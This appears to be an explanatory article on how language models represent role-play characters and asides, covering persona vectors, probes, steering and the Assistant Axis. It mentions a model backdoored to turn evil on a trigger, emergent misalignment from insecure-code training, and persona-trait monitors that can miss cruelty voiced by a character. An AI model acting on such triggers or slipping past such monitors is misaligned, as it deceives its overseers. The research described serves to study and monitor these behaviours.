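# Internal representations of in-character and out-of-character states in language models

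## Role-play, asides and what can be read inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers turn it into a chatbot in two stages. They first pre-train it on a vast body of human writing, which produces a base model that can continue almost any kind of document. They then post-train it to answer users in a helpful and fairly consistent way. The resulting speaker is called the Assistant, which users know by product names such as ChatGPT and Claude.

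A persona is any speaker a model can write as, and the Assistant is one of them. Users often ask for another, such as a detective or a historical figure. During a role-play, a model is in character when it writes as the assigned character within the fiction, and out of character when it writes about the fiction or as the Assistant. An aside is a short out-of-character passage inside a role-play. The training text contains many asides because people who role-play on internet forums often write them, usually in brackets.

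In this invented transcript, a user asks a chat model to play a lighthouse keeper in 1850 and asks how the night went. The model replies, "Wind from the north-west since dusk. I trimmed the wicks twice and did not sleep." The user asks about the supply boat, and the model's second reply is still in character, "Six days late. There is oil for nine nights more." The user asks what the keeper will do if the boat never comes. The third reply is, "(Stepping out of the story: I'm an AI. Shall we go on?)" The user agrees, and in the fourth reply the model plays the keeper again, counting his oil.

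The change of speaker is obvious in the text. Researchers can measure whether anything inside the model changes too, because anyone who runs a model on their own machine can record every number it computes. Any such change may be a stance that lasts beyond the aside and affects the fourth turn, or it may only be the network's encoding of the words "I'm an AI".

### From words to directions

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The aside in the third turn is about twenty tokens long. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the tokens so far. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. At the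 start of the third reply, an opening bracket therefore had some probability of being drawn. If the software had drawn a different token, the keeper might have gone on talking, although the model's internal state up to that point would have been exactly the same.

A typical model has several dozen layers between the text and the probabilities. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is usually several thousand long. Each layer takes in the current vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at one token in one layer is an activation. At the word "oil" in the second turn, an early activation may encode little beyond the word itself, while activations in later layers can also carry information about the century, the mood of the scene and the speaker.

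No single number in the vector need stand for any of these. Researchers look for directions instead, that is, lines in the space of possible activations along which some property varies. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means. A researcher collects activations from many passages that a model wrote as the Assistant and many that it wrote as assigned characters, averages each group and subtracts one average from the other:

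v = mean(Assistant) − mean(characters)

The projection of a new activation h onto this direction is (h · v) / |v|, which measures how far h lies along it. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with an Assistant average of (5, 1) and a character average of (1, 4). Then v is (4, −3), with length 5. The Assistant average projects to 3.4 and the character average to −1.6. If a token in the lighthouse aside had the activation (4, 2), its projection would be 2.0, on the Assistant's side of the midpoint at 0.9. Plotting the projection of each token over the four turns would show whether the aside stands out from the keeper's lines and how quickly the value falls back.

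A probe is a simple classifier for the same kind of job. It usually computes p = σ(w · h + b), where σ converts the result into a probability and the researcher fits w and b to labelled examples. If a probe fitted on other role-plays can sort the tokens of the lighthouse transcript into keeper and Assistant, then the activations contain information that distinguishes the two. The model may not use that information, and the probe may have picked up on old-fashioned vocabulary or brackets rather than the speaker.

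Steering tests whether changing a model's activations changes its output. The researcher replaces h with h + αv while the model is writing, where α sets the strength. If adding the Assistant direction during the second turn makes the keeper break off and offer help as an AI, then the direction can affect who appears to be speaking, which a probe alone cannot show. But a large α can push activations to values that no ordinary text produces, so an effect under steering does not prove that the model relies on the direction without steering.

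All of these methods need a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, the d's are the learned directions, or features, and almost all of the f's are zero at any one token. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages where it is active. In the lighthouse transcript, one feature might be active on nautical talk and another where a speaker describes itself as a machine. Researchers can also steer a model by adding a feature to its activations. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites experiments in which Templeton and colleagues (2024) did this with features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm, all strongly active on human writing that displays those traits.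 The Assistant then showed the corresponding traits.

### How an earlier turn can reach a later one

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer keeps no separate memory that it revises as a conversation goes on. It computes each token afresh, from the bottom layer to the top. What links one token to the next, apart from the words themselves, is an operation called attention. In every layer, each token leaves behind two vectors, a key and a value. A later token produces a query in the same layer, compares it with all the earlier keys, and takes in a weighted mixture of the values:

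out(t) = Σ α(t, s) · value(s), summed over all tokens s up to t

The weight α(t, s) is large where the query at t matches the key at s. Software normally stores the keys and values so the model does not have to recompute them. When the model writes the keeper's first word in the fourth turn, it can draw on results it computed at "I'm an AI" one turn earlier and at the user's original request. The model can therefore maintain a lasting state without a separate memory.

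A result that first appears in layer 30 is available to later tokens only above layer 30. In lower layers, it can affect them only through the words the model went on to write. The stored results depend entirely on the text and the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, so deleting the aside from the transcript and rerunning the model removes every trace of it. If a stance persists, it must be an interpretation of the earlier text (for instance, that the speaker is an AI playing a part) that the model computed once and reuses at later tokens, not something stored separately from the conversation. Researchers look for this by comparing activations and behaviour across turns.

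### The Assistant as an actor

One interpretation of the aside is that the Assistant was present throughout, speaking in the keeper's voice because the user asked and briefly dropping it in the third turn. The user made the request to the Assistant, after all, and a helpful assistant will play a part when asked.

Some support comes from "The persona selection model" by Marks and colleagues. It holds that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many personas and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Text in the Assistant's turns is therefore typically in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues give the example of a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play. Similarly, models trained to write insecure code without being asked can come to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations,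 but this broad change does not appear when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. What the network learns therefore depends on whether the behaviour was requested. This is evidence about the lasting effects of training, but it is little evidence about what happens within one conversation.

In another, more relevant experiment, Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin toss, and cut the message off just before the result. One task was among the model's most preferred and the other among its least. The model then had to continue the *user's* text. In one version, with the preferred task on heads, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the post-trained model consistently favoured the preferred outcome, while its base model mostly gave each side about even odds. Something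 of the Assistant evidently affects text in another speaker's voice, as one would expect if the Assistant were still active while the model plays the keeper. But Marks and colleagues list other explanations. The Assistant's traits may simply leak into everything the network writes, or the network itself may have acquired similar preferences, and neither explanation requires the Assistant to be playing the character.

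The paper's "actor" view concerns a persona that stands behind the Assistant and plays it, whereas in the lighthouse case the Assistant is itself the actor and plays the keeper. The paper distinguishes faithful actors, who set their own aims aside while in character, from unfaithful ones, who change the part to suit themselves. That distinction still applies to the lighthouse case, since an Assistant that plays the keeper faithfully might leave no sign of itself in the text. Inside the network, one would expect some signal tied to the Assistant to remain measurable during the keeper's lines.

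### The keeper in the Assistant's place

Alternatively, the keeper may have replaced the Assistant until the aside brought the Assistant back. If post-training can select one persona from many, a strong enough context might select another. Marks and colleagues cite work on the Assistant Axis, a direction running from role-played characters to the default Assistant. In that work, steering models away from the Assistant seemed to make them "forget" that they were AIs.

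They also describe a mechanism that makes replacement easier to picture. A network might be able to simulate both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies. Or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and Bob would not be lying because he does not know about them. The same distinction applies when a user asks the lighthouse keeper about telephones, which did not exist in 1850. An Assistant playing the keeper would know the answer and withhold it. If the keeper had fully replaced the Assistant, the network's weights would still contain the facts about telephones, but the simulated speaker would not know them.

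A model can stop writing in the Assistant's voice during the Assistant's own turn. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5, given only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, wrote many lines of Python, apparently because it treated the input as a fragment of a program. They also cite Nasr and colleagues (2023), who asked a chatbot to repeat one word many times and eventually got text resembling its pre-training data. Both cases are breakdowns, which differ from playing a character on request.

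The bracketed aside is harder to explain under replacement. A keeper in 1850 has no reason to mention AI, so if he is the only speaker, something other than him must produce the aside. Marks and colleagues' router view offers a candidate: post-training gives the network a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to enact, and the aside would come from that mechanism choosing again. They are unsure which of these pictures is right and do not think their observations settle it. If replacement is right, activation signals tied to the Assistant should fall away during the keeper's lines, return at or just before the bracket, and fall again in the fourth turn.

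### No standing speaker

Both accounts assume that somebody is speaking and ask who it is. Shanahan and colleagues give reasons to drop that assumption. They separate the simulator (the base model together with the software that samples from it) from the simulacra, the characters that appear when it runs. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs, goals or authentic voice of its own. With a chatbot, they write, "it is role-play all the way down". On this view, the keeper is a role, and so is the AI that steps out of the story. The bracketed aside appears in the third turn because role-play transcripts often contain one.

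They compare the character to the secret object in a game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object without naming it does not settle on one. It gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that the model likewise maintains a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation adds detail. For example, the keeper's wife has no name until a reply supplies one. They mention that a system with a hidden written monologue is an exception, since it could note down the object at the start.

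The argument works well against a firm, hidden commitment but less well against a weaker kind of persistence, because stored results from earlier turns could tilt the odds towards one object or speaker and regeneration would still produce variety. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether characters have explicit representations inside the network. They also restrict their claims to base models. They call the effect of fine-tuning unclear and allow that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down with it.

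Post-trained models sometimes still behave like base models. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and it continued with the technical metadata of a programming notebook, as if the request were a line in such a file. But they also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, outside any chat format, always changed the subject when it had to continue a list of instructions for making anthrax. Both this result and the coin experiment are hard to explain if the models are pure text predictors. Researchers comparing models before and after post-training have also found a few features that exist only afterwards, under 1% in one study that Marks and colleagues cite. These features are often related to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions. Post-training therefore adds something to the model, but it remains an open question whether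 it adds a speaker.

If there is no persistent speaker, internal signals should follow the words closely. They should be high on "I'm an AI" and low on talk of oil and wicks, and the aside should affect the fourth turn only as its text would affect any reader.

### What lasts through the conversation

Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, offers a different candidate for the thing that persists. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he proposes that users talk to a "quasi-agent" bound to the memory thread of one conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), a critical essay, quotes his definitions at length. A thread is a series of instances of a model at work, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as if it had the belief, whether or not it has a mind.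 He admits that, by this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment.

He arrives at the thread by ruling out the other candidates. The weights are only numbers and compute nothing until hardware runs them. He rules out a particular machine because providers move conversations between machines without the user noticing. He also rules out a single running copy of the model, spread over several machines, because a provider can switch models mid-conversation and the user still seems to be talking to the same partner.

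On this account, one thread runs through all four turns of the lighthouse example, but that does not settle who is speaking in any of them. The behaviour in the second turn suggests a quasi-belief that it is 1850, and the behaviour in the third suggests a quasi-belief that the speaker is an AI. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* objects that if one instruction to play a villain can reverse the quasi-beliefs, they look more like predictions fitted to the context than like a psychology. The essay would reduce the thread to a single token, produced by the preceding text and the weights that processed it. Another drawback for anyone measuring activations is that quasi-beliefs are defined only by behaviour, so no finding inside the model could show that one was absent.

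In a debate on Twitter, Chalmers went further and gave the Assistant a special status. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as writing, "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." That would fit the idea that the Assistant is the one playing the keeper. Lindsey, one of the three who proposed the persona selection model, replied that if a model fills in a transcript turn labelled John F. Kennedy with "I was born in 1917," it seems odd to say that the model realizes Kennedy. If it only role-plays him, Lindsey asked, what makes the Assistant different? He regards this as an empirical question and thinks a good deal of evidence points to symmetry between the Assistant and Kennedy.

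*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* responds that interacting with the world gives a model evidence for some self-models over others. A model that takes itself for Kennedy cannot sign a cheque or walk anywhere, and it knows dozens of languages, which does not fit what people know of him. If it takes itself for an AI assistant, it finds the users, programming tools and memory files it would expect. Training that involves acting and seeing results should therefore favour the Assistant as a self-model, however arbitrary some of its traits may be. The same argument applies to the lighthouse keeper, though four turns of conversation with a cooperative user would provide little evidence against that self-model.

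Philosophers also disagree about whether a character such as the keeper could have a mind at all. Jonathan Birch argues that it could not, because several models may share the work of simulating one character in a single conversation. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Birch's point has little force in a typical experiment, where a researcher runs one model throughout, but other disputes remain. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes realism, on which the model has the persona's mental states, from simulationism, on which the model simulates the persona. It defends a third view, that personas are fictional characters the model generates. A realist and a fictionalist could look at the same projections and agree that the Assistant signal rose at the bracket, but still disagree about what a persona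 is.

Failing to find an internal difference would not settle the question either. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* finds the existing experiments unpersuasive on this point and considers a similar study of a man named Joe Smith who has come to believe that he is Jesus. His brain would presumably represent the room, the furniture and other people much as before, but with a change in what counts as "self" and perhaps some way of handling the constant surprises. The differences might be small and in unexpected places. The essay suggests looking for them in how accurately the speaker predicts its own behaviour and in the lack of detailed memories behind the adopted identity.

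## Persona vectors: directions for character traits

A change of speaker usually brings a change of character, so it makes sense to look for changes in how the model represents character traits. A persona vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one trait. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025. Anthropic's summary of their work, *Persona vectors* (2025), concentrates on three traits: evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to hallucinate (make up information). The experiments also covered politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They used two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

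### From a description to a vector

The researcher supplies only a trait's name and a short description, and a second language model writes the rest of the material. According to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a news report on the study, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write pairs of opposed system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before a conversation begins. A pair might be "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". Claude also wrote 40 neutral questions, such as "What is your view on how to treat animals?" The model under study then answered each question ten times under each prompt. Under the evil prompt, it might reply that animals should suffer, and under the helpful one, that people should be kind to them.

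Models do not always follow such prompts, so a third model grades the replies. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) repeated the procedure on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with five pairs of prompts and 40 questions, which gave 400 replies. GPT-4.1-mini scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait. The researchers kept replies to the trait-encouraging prompts only if they scored above 50, and replies to the opposing prompts only if they scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a filter that also requires a coherence score of at least 50, which keeps garbled text out of the averages.

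The vector is the mean activation of replies with the trait minus the mean activation of replies without it. Each reply contributes one activation, averaged over all its tokens in one layer. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual words, but it also hides short passages. Suppose a 200-token reply contains a 20-token aside, and the character's lines project to 6 while the aside projects to 0. The reply's average is 5.4, close to the 6 it would have without the aside. A researcher can instead project each token separately, although the vector still comes from whole replies.

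Each layer yields its own vector, so the researcher has to choose one. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) steers with each layer's vector at the same strength, discards layers where coherence falls below 50, and picks the remaining layer with the highest trait score. *Persona Matters* uses a layer about halfway up each model. The best layer for steering may not be the best for reading. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found that steering Gemma-3-27B worked best at layer 23, while their probe generalised best at layer 32.

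### What the vectors can change and predict

When Chen and colleagues added the evil vector to a model's activations, the model began to talk about unethical acts. Adding the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent information. The vectors can therefore cause these behaviours, not just correlate with them.

Steering affects some traits much more than others. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b and steered with strengths from 0 to 2.5. They scored each trait from 0 to 100 and averaged over layers. Full-strength steering raised the score for general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, by an average of 21.4 points in Qwen3-8B and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. For nine task-related traits, such as resourcefulness, the gains were 3.8 and 2.4. Both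 models already scored at least 70 on those nine traits without steering, which left less room for an increase. The largest gains were in hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy, which the models seldom show by default.

Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, so one of the two models graded its own replies. They compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on replies from a third model and found similar curves for three traits. This supports the general pattern, though individual scores may still be wrong.

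The procedure can also fail. When the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead took an evil vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model and added it to the original. This worked, and the remaining refusals appeared in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A model can therefore have a usable direction for a trait it refuses to act out when asked.

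Persona vectors are also useful for monitoring. Chen and colleagues wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and combined them with various questions. Before the model wrote anything, they projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the persona vector. Anthropic reports that the projection onto the evil vector tended to be high when the model was about to give an evil reply, with similar results for sycophancy and hallucination. Karny and colleagues used the same idea to build an interface that takes a reading at the end of a system prompt and shows users what personality to expect before they start chatting.

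In a forum summary, also called *Persona vectors*, Chen and colleagues say it is unclear why a vector made from replies works on a prompt. They conjecture that personas are hidden factors that persist for many tokens. This would fit the idea of a lasting stance.

In the lighthouse conversation, a reading taken just before the third reply can at best indicate how likely an aside is, because each token is sampled at random.

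The other limit is that the prompts ranged from trait-discouraging to trait-encouraging, so the correlation mainly tests whether the projection can distinguish between kinds of prompt. For example, ten replies under a strongly evil prompt might all have projections near 8 and trait scores near 90, while ten under a kind prompt have projections near 1 and scores near 5. The overall correlation would be close to perfect even if the projection couldn't show which of the ten evil replies was worst, and anyone could make the same prediction by reading the prompt. In the lighthouse conversation, the original request stays in place through all four turns, so a useful test would measure how well a vector tracks changes under one set of instructions.

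*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It studies a model fine-tuned to be evil only when a trigger appears in the prompt. Without the trigger, both the projection onto the evil vector and the evil score stayed near baseline. With it, the projection tracked how evil the replies were. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the vector was detecting a temporary change. But the trigger is itself a difference in the prompt, a cue that a spontaneous aside lacks.

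### A cruel keeper and a cruel Assistant

*Personascope*, a project that measures how deeply models adopt personas, defines a persona by its goals, beliefs and values as well as its traits, so different personas can share a trait. Chen and colleagues present their vectors as a way to monitor the Assistant's personality. In role-play, unlike in ordinary chat, it is unclear whether the personality being monitored is the Assistant's or the character's.

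Suppose a user asks for a cruel lighthouse keeper who wrecks ships for their cargo, and the model writes, "I saw her lamps at midnight and put mine out. There was brandy on the beach by morning." Now suppose fine-tuning has made another model malicious, and it gives a user who wants to comfort a grieving friend advice meant to hurt him. The evil projection would probably be high in both cases, even though the first Assistant is kind and doing what the user asked, while the second has itself turned cruel.

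The ambiguity comes from the subtraction that produces the vector. As a simplification, treat an activation as a sum of parts for the speaker, the trait and the topic:

evil prompt: h₁ ≈ AI + cruel + animals

helpful prompt: h₂ ≈ AI + kind + animals

h₁ − h₂ ≈ cruel − kind

Both prompts describe an AI, so whatever the model represents about being an AI cancels out. Researchers do this deliberately to isolate the trait from everything else the replies have in common, but it also removes the information that would identify the speaker. Finding a direction for the speaker requires contrasting different speakers, as *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) does with a wide range of characters.

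The table gives the evil readings one would expect if the vector responded only to the cruelty of the current speaker's words.

| Assistant | Keeper | Keeper's lines | Aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind | gentle | low | low |
| kind | cruel | high | low |
| cruel | gentle | low | high |
| cruel | cruel | high | high |

The model steps out of the story in every row, but the evil projection changes only when the keeper and the Assistant differ in cruelty. With the original, gentle keeper, the aside would not noticeably change the projection. Even a clear drop is ambiguous, because the projection should also fall if the wrecker repents in character and writes, "God forgive me, I lit the lamp again."

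A low projection on the cruel keeper's lines would also be hard to interpret. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models playing villains struggled most with manipulative characters and did better with arrogant or ambitious ones. They lost the most marks on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. A model asked to play a murderous wrecker may produce a merely bad-tempered one, and the low projection would then reflect a weak performance rather than a return to the Assistant.

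The trait need not belong to the speaker. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adapts the procedure for models that have not had chat training. It replaces the system prompt with a third-person description of a harmful man called Alex and asks what Alex would do if he found a neighbour's wallet. The vector therefore comes from text about an evil person whose narrator may be decent. An Assistant that steps out of the story to discuss the keeper's crimes could plausibly increase activation along this kind of vector too.

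Real conversations contain similar mixtures. When Chen and colleagues searched a large collection of user chats for examples likely to make a model more sycophantic, requests for romantic or sexual role-play were among the examples that activated the sycophancy vector. The activation might come from the Assistant's eagerness to please or from a character's affectionate lines, and the vector alone cannot distinguish the two.

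*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that some directions represent more than a single trait. It examines a sparse feature that can steer a model towards harmful behaviour. In pre-training documents, this feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature and interprets it as representing a simulated character with consistent traits. That may be right, but the feature is active both on such quotations and when a model has itself become misaligned, so its activity doesn't show whether the Assistant is quoting a villain, playing one or behaving like one.

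Some evidence suggests that models playing malicious characters behave differently from models made malicious by training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gave models a questionnaire that measures how much weight a person places on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 answered it while playing eight toxic characters. They scored low on care and fairness, even where they scored at the top of the scale on the other values. None of the eight characters' answers matched those of models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model broadly malicious. The comparison covers questionnaire answers, not activations, but it suggests that several measurements together might distinguish played from trained malice where a single evil score does not.

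Adding trait vectors together is not a reliable way to represent a whole character, though. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits. Some pairs combined well, but in others both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each vector was used alone. The sum of the vectors for cruelty, humor and sociability may therefore not match the model's representation of a keeper with all three traits.

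### When the speaker changes the measurement

The sum above assumed that a model represents cruelty the same way whoever is speaking. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tests this by extracting trait vectors while a model is prompted to take on various personas, rather than only from the default Assistant, as is normal. The same trait, such as assertiveness, gave materially different vectors under different personas. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they corresponded to differences in how the model behaved under steering and how well probes worked. The study concludes that steering and probes may become less reliable as a model moves away from the Assistant.

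For example, suppose that cruelty moves the Assistant's activations in the direction (1, 0) but moves the cruel keeper's in the direction (0.6, 0.8). A line with five units of cruelty then shifts the keeper's activation by (3, 4). This shift projects to 5 on the keeper's own vector but only 3 on the Assistant's, so a monitor that uses the Assistant's vector and raises an alarm at 4 would miss the line. The monitor might also raise a false alarm at a mildly unpleasant remark if the keeper's ordinary talk of oil and wicks already projects to 2 on the Assistant's vector.

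In a closely related experiment on preferences, Gilg and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to choose between two tasks and used the choices to calculate how much each model liked each task. With the models in their default Assistant persona, they fitted a probe for each model to predict these values from its activations on 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

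They then gave Gemma an evil persona. Under the Assistant persona, the probe had scored replies that carried out harmful requests 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful replies 1.15 points higher. The score evidently depended on what the current persona preferred, so a high score no longer indicated a harmless reply once the persona changed.

The probe partly carried over to the evil persona. That persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.146), so a probe that merely reproduced the Assistant's preferences should have predicted them poorly. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's preferences at +0.243, which is evidence of some shared mechanism but accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Across seven personas, each probe did better on the others than the similarity of their preferences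 would suggest, but remained biased towards the persona it was trained on.

The effect of steering also depended on the persona. In open-ended conversation, adding the Assistant's preference direction appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. When the model was playing the Assistant, adding the same direction changed its stance and its willingness to do things but did not make it measurably evil.

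These results bear on the idea that the Assistant is an actor playing the keeper. Gilg and colleagues point out that if one agent played every persona, probes trained across personas might be expected to reveal a common set of preferences. They found no clear sign of one. This is weak evidence against the idea that the Assistant's own preferences stay active in every role, although a faithful actor might set those preferences aside, and a linear probe could miss them.

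The sharing of representations between personas also has limits. Probes transferred almost not at all, in either direction, between the default Assistant in Qwen-3.5-122B and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep their personas more separate, but the sadist also came from fine-tuning rather than a prompt, so either difference could explain the result. This is still a reason for caution when comparing a cruel keeper with a cruel Assistant, because a method that partly works on a role requested in a prompt may fail on a character installed by training.

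*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more favourable results. It estimates a model's personality by finding where a neutral prompt falls along a persona vector. The paper reports that these scores were much more stable than those from existing methods, even when the questionnaire or the role-play changed. The two findings are compatible because a method can be more stable than others and still score a particular character too high or too low.

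A cruelty vector extracted from the Assistant is therefore not enough to track the lighthouse keeper's cruelty. A researcher could also have the model play a cruel keeper and a gentle one, extract a vector from the contrast, and compare it with the Assistant's. If activation along both vectors falls at the bracket, the cruelty has probably gone. If it changes only along the Assistant's vector, the speaker may have changed without any change in cruelty.

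## The Assistant Axis: distance from the default speaker

Lu and colleagues derived the Assistant Axis, a direction for the speaker rather than for a trait, by having three open models play hundreds of characters and comparing the average activations for each character with those of the ordinary Assistant. If a model represents the change of speaker in the lighthouse conversation, its activations should have a low projection onto this axis while the keeper talks and a higher one at "I'm an AI".

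The models were Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. None was among the strongest models when the work came out in January 2026, and none wrote out a chain of thought before answering. Qwen 3 can do this, but the researchers switched it off.

### A map of 275 characters

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate 275 roles, from editors and gamers to oracles and hive minds. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role and a shared list of 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role. Each model also answered the questions without an assigned role, once with no system prompt and four times under prompts such as "Respond as yourself".

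GPT-4.1-mini then graded each role-play reply from 0 to 3:

- 0: the model refuses to answer.
- 1: it says it cannot be the character but offers related help.
- 2: it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role, as an "altruistic AI" would for the role of altruist.
- 3: it plays the character fully and does not mention being an AI.

Lu and colleagues averaged replies graded 3 (full role-play) separately from those graded 2 (partial role-play), so a single role, such as a robot, could produce two vectors. They kept a role if it had at least ten replies with one of those grades. This left between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model.

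Each role vector is the mean activation in the model's middle layer over all tokens of the relevant replies. It marks where a character's replies lie in activation space, whereas a persona vector is the difference between two opposed averages. Together, the role vectors show where different characters' replies lie relative to one another.

Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main directions on this map. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Explaining 70% of the variation between roles took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper about what would count as an individual mind in a language model, calls this space "remarkably low-dimensional", given that each activation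 contains thousands of numbers.

Some of that simplicity comes from the averaging. Every role answered the same questions, and a vector can pool hundreds of replies, so most differences in topic and wording cancel out before the analysis. Individual replies keep those differences. When Lu and colleagues took 18,777 Assistant replies to prompts from a collection of real chats, the components of persona space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. They think the rest probably reflects the replies' topics and sentence structure. Activations measured during an aside will also reflect much besides who is speaking.

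### From the map to an axis

The first component had a similar meaning in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. The order of the roles along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components differed more between models. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, while in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

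Lu and colleagues then measured where the default Assistant fell among the roles. They scaled each of the top ten components so that the two most extreme roles lay at 0 and 1. The Assistant was extreme on the first component, only 0.03 from one end. It was fairly ordinary on the other nine, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the midpoint.

This suggested a more direct way to measure how far a model is from its default:

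axis = mean(default Assistant) − mean(full role-play vectors)

The researchers calculated this difference separately in every layer and compared it with the first component by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The similarity was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 in all layers. A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are not interchangeable, but they are much closer than two random directions, which are almost always nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions.

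Descriptions of the work do not always distinguish the first component from the difference of means. *Where is the Mind?* calls the first component the "Assistant Axis", as does one passage of Anthropic's summary, but Lu and colleagues use the difference of means in their main experiments. They recommend it because the first component does not mean the same thing in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier relative of Llama 3.3, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the others, and the default Assistant was not at one end of it.

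A difference of means always separates the two averages used to compute it, so a researcher could compute an axis from the Assistant to any set of characters. The axis's existence alone is not a discovery. The more informative result is that, in three models from three companies, the characters themselves differ most along roughly the same direction as this axis. The researchers found that direction without using the Assistant's average.

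The exact choice of characters also seems to matter little. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the English axis in Qwen 3 32B from only 30 random roles and 50 questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about the same as the similarity between two of their own independent runs (0.969).

### A worked projection

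Suppose again that activations had only two numbers. Let the default Assistant's average be (4, 1) and the average of the fully played roles be (0.5, 3). The difference is (3.5, −2), which has length 4.03. Dividing by that length gives an axis of length 1:

v ≈ (0.868, −0.496)

The projection of an activation h is then h · v. For the Assistant it is 4 × 0.868 − 1 × 0.496 = 2.98, and for the average role it is 0.5 × 0.868 − 3 × 0.496 = −1.05. An activation of (2, 2) projects to 0.74, just below the midpoint of 0.96, on the characters' side.

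Steering away from the Assistant with a strength of 2 turns the activation (2, 2) into (2, 2) − 2v, or about (0.26, 2.99). Its projection falls to −1.26, which is farther from the Assistant than the average role.

### Pushing a model along the axis

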